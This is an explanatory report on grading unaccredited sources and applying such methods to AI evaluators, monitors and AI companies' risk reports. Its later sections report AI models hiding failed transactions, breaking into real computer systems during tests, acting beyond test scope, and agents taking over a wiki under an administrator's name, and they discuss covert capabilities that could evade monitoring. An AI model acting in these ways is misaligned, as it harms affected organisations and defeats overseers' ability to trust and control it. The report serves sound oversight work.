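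Officials benefit from the same kind of checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel* describes a US government report on Muslims in Bolivia that wrongly called a Sunni organisation Shia. The government had circulated the report internally without noticing the error. After the federation published the report without permission, a representative of the Sunni organisation wrote from La Paz to correct it.

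These conditions come from a handful of cases that people chose to write about because they already knew the outcome. They are reasons to trust one claim more than another, but they have not been tested as a formula. A claim can also be true while meeting few of them. For example, an outsider who suspected in 2002 that Iraq had no hidden weapons could not have proved it with photographs.

### Who answers for a mistake?

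*Understanding Nuclear Threats* (Zegart, 2023), a presentation to advisers at the US Department of Energy, contrasts government agencies' mandatory, formal peer review with the voluntary, informal review in OSINT. It also notes that outside analysts work faster and have more varied backgrounds. The agencies' review did not prevent the Iraq failure, but an agency can require its analysts to show their work to a colleague, which nobody can require of a hobbyist.

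Ashdown (2022), in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, argues that government and public analysts differ mainly in accountability. Government analysts work in secret, but they have a chain of command, central standards and elected politicians who are supposed to supervise their agency. It is unclear who holds public analysts to account, by what standards, or what happens after they make a serious mistake, even though they work largely in the open. Ashdown thinks the quality of public analysis probably varies widely, and doubts that anyone could impose a single standard on people who are, in effect, publishing opinions.

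Some organisations have set rules for themselves. Bellingcat has editorial standards, and the Open Nuclear Network, a research group, has a code of ethics. Readers can hold the organisations to these rules, but they bind only those who choose to adopt them.

Analysts who want attention also have a reason to publish early and to choose the more dramatic interpretation. Ashdown observes that later changes to an assessment consistently get less attention than the original. Someone who read about the crater at Natanz on 8 July 2020 could easily have missed the rubble pile on 9 July. A minister who receives an OSINT warning should therefore ask for the latest version and find out whether the analyst has ever published a correction. Lewis and Eveleth published their correction, about the date construction began, in the same article as their discovery.

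## How can sources be graded without accreditation?

Intelligence officers, nuclear inspectors and judges often have to use information from unaccredited sources. They have developed ways to grade the source, the claim or the method directly, and a board or ministry could adopt most of them.

### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO forces still use a version of it. An officer who receives a report gives it a letter for the source and a number for the claim. The US Army's wording in the 1970s was:

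| Letter | Source | Number | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter grades the source by how often its past reports proved true, and the number grades the claim by how well it fits everything else the officer knows. The code separates the two grades because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour, and an unreliable one can be the first to notice something real. Keeping them separate also prevents double counting. If an officer marks a rumour "probably true" only because it came from an A source, a reader who sees A2 will think there are two reasons to believe it when there is only one.

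F means that a source's reliability can't be judged, and 6 means that a claim's accuracy can't be judged, so neither is the lowest grade. A new AI evaluator with no record gets an F, while one that has repeatedly raised false alarms gets an E. A board that reads F as worse than E would penalise an evaluator for being new.

Suppose the nonprofit in the bank's case has issued 14 earlier warnings about models that conceal errors, and that developers or other testers confirmed 11, two were wrong and one is unresolved. B is then a fair grade for the nonprofit. Its new report makes three claims, which deserve different grades.

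| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The original model hid some failed transfers | B1 | The developer admits it |
| The repaired model still hides them in overnight runs | B3 | It fits the earlier fault, but nobody else has tested it |
| The developer's future models will escape human control | F6 | The nonprofit has no record on such questions, and the board has nothing to compare the claim with |

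A single grade for the whole report would conceal these differences. If the bank's own trial caught the repaired model hiding a failure overnight, the second claim would become B1. The nonprofit's letter grade should change only as its record grows.

### How officers read the grades

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing a course for intelligence officers. In one task they saw a report's reliability letter and estimated how likely it was to carry each accuracy number, or the reverse. Ten captains (27%) treated the two scales as unrelated, as the Army's manual required. The other 27 expected an A to come with a 1, a B with a 2, and so on.

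Officers had graded real reports in the same way. Samet describes an earlier field exercise in which matching pairs, from A1 to F6, made up 87% of all ratings, with B2 alone at 74%. The code has 36 combinations, but a commander learns very little from it if three quarters of reports get the same one.

The captains also disagreed about what the words meant. Some thought a report from a "fairly reliable" source had a 40% chance of being true, and others put it as high as 80%. The range for "possibly true" was the same. The captains agreed much more on the order of the grades, so the code is more useful for ranking reports than for showing how likely each is to be true.

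When the letter for the source's reliability conflicted with the number for the report's credibility, the captains usually relied on the number. They gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) about a 75% chance of being true, but an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) only about 38%.

Merging the scales is partly reasonable. Samet points out that when an officer knows nothing else about a claim, the source's record is the best available estimate of whether the claim is true. An officer who ignored the record, as the manual demanded, could only write 6.

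The experiment was small, and 16 of the captains had never used the scales before the course. Samet also excluded 12 other officers whose answers were incoherent, so ordinary users may disagree more than the captains did. In 2023, David Mandel, Daniel Irwin and colleagues found no evidence that intelligence analysts gave the number more weight than the letter when they judged accuracy, so the preference for the number may not be general.

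Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, argue that codes with ratings such as "possibly true" mask subjective judgement instead of guiding it. They recommend that officers give numerical probabilities and revise them as information arrives. Samet had similarly proposed a single number for the chance that a report is true, with the source's record kept separately. Brown and Shuford (1973), in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, add that people can score numerical probabilities afterwards. If an officer gives 100 reports a 70% chance each, about 70 should turn out to be true, whereas a rating of "possibly true" provides no figure to check.

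A board could answer the code's two questions with numbers instead of grades. Its note on the nonprofit might read, "Of the group's 13 resolved warnings, 11 were confirmed. We estimate a 55% chance that the repaired model still hides failures overnight."

### How nuclear inspectors handle tips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most of its information comes from its own inspections and from the countries themselves, which send it about 700,000 accounting entries a year. It also uses open sources, such as scientific papers, trade data and commercial satellite images. A very small part of its information is tips about a country from another government, an organisation or an individual.

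The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains how staff treat this outside material. Suppose staff find an article about experiments to convert uranium from one chemical form to another. A specialist asks whether the source is credible, whether the results contain technical mistakes, and whether the work is relevant to the country's obligations. If the work is irrelevant, the Agency drops the matter. Otherwise, the Agency may ask the government for an explanation or send inspectors.

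A team responsible for that country also compares the article with everything else the Agency knows, and other staff review the team's conclusions. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, the Agency validates tips and looks for corroborating information. When it follows up on a tip, it always starts by raising the matter with the country.

Both documents are the Agency's own descriptions of its procedures, so they are weak evidence of how well the procedures work. The 2014 report says that some tips lacked credibility and others were accurate, but not how many. It does show that an inspector can use a tip without trusting the person who sent it. The tip only has to be good enough to justify a question, and the answer or the inspection then provides better evidence.

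A bank can treat a monitor's warning in the same way by asking the developer for the logs of its overnight runs. Unlike the Agency, the bank has no legal right to inspect, so it needs to put access to the logs in its contract. Asking also gives the developer a chance to remove evidence, so the bank should save any public evidence first.

### Evidence that other people can check

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) explains how to save online evidence so that a court or a rival investigator can examine it. The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it mainly for people who investigate war crimes and human rights abuses.

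An investigator who finds an important web page should save the whole page, its underlying code and any attached files, and record the address, the time and who collected it. The investigator should also calculate a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents that changes if even one character of the file changes. The investigator keeps the original untouched, works on a copy, and logs everyone who handles either. The investigator then verifies the source, the technical data inside the file, and the content, such as whether a building in a video stands where the uploader said it did.

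Suppose a monitor saves a developer's safety policy, which promises to test every model for concealment. Three months later the promise has disappeared, and the company denies ever making it. A hash of the saved file can show that the file has not changed since the monitor calculated the hash, but not that the page was ever online, because the monitor could have forged the file first. A copy in a public web archive would be better evidence because someone other than the monitor made it.

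Evaluators can apply the same discipline to their tests by keeping complete transcripts and recording the exact model version and every setting, so that another team could repeat the work. The protocol is voluntary and nobody accredits the people who follow it, but a director who knows nothing about AI can still ask whether an evaluator has kept these records.

### The Daubert test

American judges have to decide whether a jury may hear an expert at all. Under a rule from 1923, they asked only whether specialists in the field generally accepted the expert's method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to look at the method more broadly. They may consider:

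- whether people can test the method, and have done so;
- how often it gives wrong answers, and whether standards control its use;
- whether other experts have reviewed it, usually before publication;
- whether specialists generally accept it.

No single factor is decisive. This helps an unaccredited evaluator, because a new AI test is very unlikely to be generally accepted yet, so it might have failed under the older rule.

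The nonprofit's test for concealment would do well on the first factor, because the bank could plant failed transfers in a dummy system and check whether the test detects a model hiding them. The error rate would be unknown unless the nonprofit had also run the test on models known to be honest. Peer review might consist of a few comments from other evaluators. A judge could reasonably admit the measurement but exclude the nonprofit's opinion about future models, because the method behind that opinion has no known error rate.

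The test works only if judges can apply it. In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges and found that fewer than one in ten clearly understood what it means to test a scientific claim or what an error rate is. This is one reason Caudill, Collins and Evans would have judges look for consensus instead.

Under *Daubert*, a judge decides whether an expert may testify, and the jury decides how much weight the testimony deserves. Cooke's classical model calculates that weight from the expert's performance.

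### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed the model in the 1980s to combine experts' estimates of risks such as accidents at industrial plants. An analyst first writes seed questions, often about ten. The analyst knows the answers, or will learn them soon, but the experts do not. For each question, each expert gives three figures that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

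These figures divide the possible answers into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest band in the long run, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. The analyst measures how far the actual shares (s) are from these expected shares (p):

D = sum over the four bands of s × ln(s ÷ p)

With N seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least 2 × N × D. This is roughly how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

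An expert could stay well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score. It compares the expert's probabilities with an even spread over all plausible answers:

information = sum over the four bands of p × ln(p ÷ r)

Here r is the share of the plausible range that each band covers. Narrower ranges score higher, and the analyst averages the result over the questions. To get each expert's weight, the analyst multiplies the two scores and rescales the results to add up to 100%, as Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke explain in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial*. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probabilities on the question that matters.

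Suppose the bank asks the nonprofit and the developer's test team ten seed questions, each about a percentage score on some AI test. For simplicity, suppose the nonprofit answers every question with the figures 30, 50 and 70, and the developer's team answers every question with 45, 50 and 55.

| | Ideal | Nonprofit | Developer's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the lowest band | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
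| In the second band | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| In the third band | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| In the highest band | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| Calibration × information | | 0.38 | 0.025 |
| Weight | | 94% | 6% |

The developer's team gave narrower ranges, but half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. The narrower ranges tripled its information score, which was far too little to make up for a calibration score about 50 times lower.

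The bank then asks how likely the repaired model is to hide more than five failed transfers per 1,000 in overnight runs. The nonprofit says 40% and the developer's team says 5%. The weighted answer is 38% (0.94 × 40% + 0.06 × 5%), while equal weights would give 22.5%. Analysts often also set a minimum calibration score. A minimum of 0.05 would give the developer's team no weight, so the answer would be 40%.

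However, ten questions is a small sample. If two of the team's five misses had fallen just inside its ranges, one at each end, its calibration score would have been 0.31 and its weight 59%. So the bank should treat the weights as a rough guide and ask more questions if it can.

### Do the weights improve forecasts?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared ways of combining forecasts, using answers from 530 experts to 580 seed questions. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights was 46% better than combining only their middle estimates with equal weights, and combining the ranges with performance weights was 65% better. An earlier version (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), which covered 49 studies, reported improvements of 29% and 58%.

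If the simple method's error is set at 100, asking for ranges reduces it to 54, and adding performance weights reduces it to 35. More than half of the gain in the published version came from asking for ranges, which a board can do without scoring anyone.

It is fairer to test the weights on questions that played no part in setting them. Eggstaff and colleagues did this in 2014 by calculating weights from some of a study's seed questions and testing them on the rest, repeating this with different splits. An article in the magazine Resources presents the results for 62 studies as clear support for performance weights. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reported that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 more recent studies. Chance alone would produce a result that lopsided less than once in 1,000 times.

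In 2008, Robert Clemen found weaker support for performance weights. In 14 studies, he left out one seed question at a time and tested the weights on it. Performance weights beat equal weights in only nine of the studies. If neither method were better, performance weights would still win at least nine about a fifth of the time. Cooke replied that this test is unfair to performance weights, because removing a question raises the weight of an expert who got it badly wrong, just before the test on that same question.

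The later tests are larger than Clemen's and deserve more weight. But Cooke took part in much of this research, and the comparison of 62 studies measures success by combining calibration and information, the same qualities used to set the weights, so we should expect the weighting to show some advantage on that measure.

*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, makes the more basic objection that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because the relevant expertise is so hard to measure. Someone may do well on the seed questions and badly on the real one if the two require different knowledge.

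This objection is serious for AI, where the most important questions have no close precedents. But it does not support choosing experts by reputation. Cooke writes in *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. The real alternative is weighting experts equally, and even that needs care. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts' single-figure forecasts are sometimes wrong by enormous amounts, and shows with simulated data that averages of such forecasts may never converge, however many experts contribute.

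A board with a few evaluators and a dozen seed questions can most safely use the method to identify badly overconfident sources. Differences between two reasonably calibrated sources will usually be too uncertain to justify very different weights.

### Seed questions for AI evaluators

A good seed question requires the same kind of judgement as the real one, and has a numerical answer that none of the sources can look up or control. The bank could ask evaluators for their three figures on questions such as these:

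- A second team will rerun another evaluator's concealment test on a saved copy of the model. What percentage of failures will it find hidden?
- What will the developer's next model score on a named hacking benchmark, when an outside laboratory runs it with these settings?
- Human reviewers will read 300 transcripts that an AI grader has marked as honest. In how many will they find a concealed failure?
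- How many of the 600 failed transfers in the bank's own trial will the model hide?

The first question is about somebody else's test because an evaluator knows far more about its own tests, and could score well by choosing ones that are easy to repeat. The second would be unfair if the developer's team also answered it, since the team may already have seen the result. We would also learn little from it if models already scored close to 100%, because everyone would give nearly the same range.

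The third and fourth questions are closest to the bank's problem, so most of its seed questions should be like them. Seed questions cannot test a prediction that AI will escape human control, for the same reason that track records help little with unprecedented events.

Ten good questions could take a team months to write and resolve, which is a lot of work for one purchase. An insurer or a banking association could put the same questions to every willing evaluator once a year and share the scores with its members. The questions would need to be new each year, because evaluators could look up the answers to old ones.

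## How reliable are AI companies' reports on their own models?

AI companies' reports are usually good evidence about the events and measurements they describe in detail. They are weaker evidence that a model is safe, because the company itself chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided what to publish.

| Document | What it contains | When it appears | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
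| System card | Test results, known faults and safeguards for one model | With a new model | Which tests to run, and with what settings |
| Risk report | An argument that the danger from the company's models is at a stated level, such as "low" | Every three to six months at Anthropic | The threat scenarios, the thresholds and the redactions |
| Incident report | What went wrong, how the company found out and what it changed | After a failure, sometimes months later | What counts as an incident, and how widely to search for others |

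### Who writes and reviews them

AI companies' own staff write these reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Four named people wrote the report, two others reviewed it internally, and METR reviewed it from outside. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out.

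Outside review can change a report after publication. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the March one. The review of the February version is more useful to a board that wants to know how careful the company is without outside help.

Anthropic's next full report came out on 14 August 2026 and runs to 186 pages. It covers the company's models as they stood on 15 July, including Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. In one section, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the risk assessment. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so. METR published its review of the section on misalignment on 20 October, more than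 three months after the report's 15 July cutoff.

### METR's review of the misalignment claim

A model is misaligned, roughly, if it pursues aims or uses methods its developer would reject. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

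Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. It divides misalignment into known kinds, unknown kinds that would appear in many contexts, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular ones. For each, the risk depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is true by definition but helps only if someone can measure the three quantities.

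Anthropic's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and carry out something harmful without leaving signs in their written reasoning or actions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

Suppose pre-release tests miss 10% of dangerous models, and monitoring misses 10% of the harmful acts that follow. If these errors are independent, both safeguards fail 1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can hide from both, the chance that both fail rises to about 6% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), even though neither safeguard has become worse at catching a model that cannot hide.

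Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote METR's review, said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

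These findings are compatible. A bank may be safe from a new clerk because the clerk does not yet understand the payment system. The clerk's ignorance is a good reason to expect no theft this month, but it isn't evidence that the clerk is honest, and it ends once the clerk learns the system.

A Bayesian calculation, again with invented figures, shows the difference. A minister initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Suppose Anthropic's methods would produce a rating of "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low, but also in 70% of cases where it is high. A "low" rating then reduces the minister's estimate only to 7.6%. Suppose tests also show that the model lacks skills it would need to cause a catastrophe, and that this result is nine times as likely if the risk is low as if it is high. The estimate falls to 0.9%. Most of the reduction comes from the model's lack of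 skill, so the estimate would return to 7.6% for a more capable model that had those skills.

METR read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold each example, but the public still got too favourable a picture. Outside readers know from METR's remark that they should discount the public evidence, but they can't work out by how much.

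METR's reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They could find gaps in the reasoning but could not check Anthropic's facts against raw records. They agreed that the risk was low, but that conclusion depends on Anthropic's facts being correct.

### Right conclusions with weak support

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of Anthropic's work. In February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

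METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A reader who saw only the headline "METR agrees" would have thought the survey was sound.

In November METR examined the equivalent section of the August report, this time with extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by 15 July. SiliconANGLE describes this threshold as progress at twice the pace it had before AI sped it up. Anthropic had reported that its models had not reached the threshold, but that it was less confident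 of this than before.

The company also writes the thresholds. In the August report, it changed those for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a leading company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. Some changes are reasonable, since a badly worded threshold can cause false alarms. But a board should compare the old and new wording before it is reassured by a statement that no model has crossed a threshold.

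### Two misleading benchmark scores

Benchmark scores can mislead even when they are accurate, although they look easier to trust than ratings such as "low". Two cases from the early days of reasoning models show how this can happen.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that every model then on offer scored below 2%, while o3 could get over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. OpenAI released o3 the following April. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, published its own results on 18 April and measured o3's score at about 10%.

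Several differences could explain the gap. Dataconomy notes that the public model was tuned for chat and product use and had less computing power than the December version. Epoch also used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI may have used better supporting software. The small print of OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, so BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* does not accuse the company of lying. Still, someone who remembered only the higher figure from the announcement would have expected the public version of o3 to solve two and a half times as many problems as it did.

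Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's questions, and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50 that Epoch held back. This does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on them, but a reader in December 2024 needed to know about OpenAI's involvement.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score from a different version of the model than the one people could download. The score was 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and it put Maverick in second place. It came from an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena changed its own policies. It later tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

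Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the leaderboard before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of the study. If a company can try many versions and publish only the best score, luck alone will inflate that score. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

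Practice has since improved for models that people can buy. Developers now usually state the computing effort and tools used to get a score, and organisations such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run many of the same tests on the public versions. FrontierMath is now of little use for measuring the best models. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier.

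Models that companies keep for internal use are harder to check. Anthropic's figures put Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general capability index, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work, but customers can't test this. For a product on sale, the bank's board can at least ask whether the developer measured concealment on the version it is offering, at the computing budget the bank will pay for.

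### When companies report their own failures

A company's admission of failure deserves less weight if a victim or a government already knows about the incident. The company then loses little by confirming it, so the confirmation reveals little about its candour.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were taking cybersecurity tests made by an outside partner, who had connected them to the internet by mistake. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had not noticed the incidents until an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents earlier that month prompted it to look back through its records. The company disclosed the incidents quickly after this late search.

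The first account was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used AI agents to find and scan about 141,000 transcripts, partly because it wanted to publish quickly. The agents missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August because they were gathering material for an upcoming outside review by METR, and the transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January.

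Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is a useful check, because a method that caught only half of such incidents would have had about a 6% chance of catching all four (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). But the four were similar, and the searchers already knew what they looked like, so the result is weaker evidence that the method would catch a different kind of failure.

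Anthropic's interpretation of the events changed more than the facts it reported did. In a letter to Congress, it attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration and played down the idea that its models had misaligned goals. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company later backed away from this explanation, and Amodei conceded that it could have handled the letter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

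The company adds that it had described both problems in earlier system cards. A careful customer could therefore have known about them before they led to break-ins, which is a point in favour of system cards. But it would have been hard to tell in advance which of the many faults listed in a card would matter.

The public did not have to depend on Anthropic to hear about a fifth incident, because it happened in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had acted outside the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 11 weeks later and reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs.

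Anthropic disclosed that its filters against helping people build biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider would have struggled to discover this, so Anthropic could probably have stayed silent. But the disclosure was in the fourth section of a very long report, and most news coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating. A board that relies on the executive summary or the press can miss a company's most important disclosure.

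OpenAI's disclosures were more scattered. In a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, it described the incidents that fell outside METR and Redwood's investigation. In another case, its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. From 26 May, some of them made edits under an administrator's name. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that the incident became public only in September and that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months. The piece is an opinion column, and its wording is tentative. If Moody is right, OpenAI's earlier silence about the wiki was not evidence that nothing had happened.

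### Penalties for false statements

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some false reassurances illegal. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from such models or about how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

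Only the larger developers face penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably deter them more than the fine.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and do so in one of a few ways, such as through help with a biological weapon. An inflated mathematics score would not count. A false claim that the bank's model never hides a failed transfer would not count either, unless the losses could be enormous.

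Even a claim about catastrophe may be too vague to be false. A rating of "low" with no number attached is hard to prove a lie, and METR's view that the rating was probably right but badly supported would help a company show good faith. A prosecutor would have a better case against a specific false statement, such as a company's claim that it had screened every conversation.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model and to say how far outsiders were involved. All frontier developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Many of the 2026 break-ins may not count as critical safety incidents, because the definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this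 happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

### The companies' case for reporting on themselves

Companies have good arguments for writing these reports themselves. They can act quickly, while an outsider would have needed weeks to negotiate access to the records that Anthropic scanned in July. The missed transcripts show that working quickly can lead to oversights, but the people whose systems the models had entered needed to know promptly.

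AI companies also have access that nobody else is likely to get. An evaluator the size of METR could not have assembled and searched 481 million transcripts from separate parts of Anthropic without the company doing most of the work. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of risk reports but came to value them because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a lot of alarming information.

Secrecy is harder to assess. Anthropic redacted METR's November study of AI research to avoid speeding up its rivals. If faster progress makes AI more dangerous, publishing everything could increase the risk the report is meant to describe. SB 53 makes some allowance for this by letting developers redact trade secrets and security information from the documents it requires, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

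Cotra replies that secrecy also slows safety work. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so their researchers learn about one another's methods mainly from papers, system cards and risk reports. These documents rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a safeguard and test whether it works.

Redaction does the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous. METR found that much of what Anthropic redacted from the November study had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. If the redacted material is a plain fact, such as the date of an incident, readers lose much less by relying on someone who has seen it.

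Companies also worry that disclosing problems will count against them. If a bank rejects Anthropic because it reported four break-ins and chooses a rival that reported none, the bank may be rewarding the rival for not looking for them. The board can reduce this problem by asking every supplier how many transcripts it searched, what it searched for, and whether the search found incidents it already knew about.

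## How well have AI evaluators, monitors and government institutes done?

To judge outsiders who contradict suppliers' reports, a board needs to know what those outsiders have claimed in the past, whether anyone else could check those claims, and how accurate they turned out to be.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of four hours should succeed at about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

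The set of 228 tasks that METR used until November 2026 covers mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest less than 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it could not get a usable time this way and relied on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

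odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. The odds of success are 4 to 1, or 80%, on a one-hour task and 1 to 4, or 20%, on a 16-hour task. This model's 80% time horizon is therefore one hour. A bank would want far better than 80% reliability, but METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

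A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of completing each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How precise the figures are

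METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, scored about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its own tasks and results and refitting the curve. The intervals overlap a great deal, but METR ran both models on the same tasks, so a direct comparison is more reliable than the overlap suggests.

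The intervals are wide because few of the tasks are long. Only 19 of the software tasks take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

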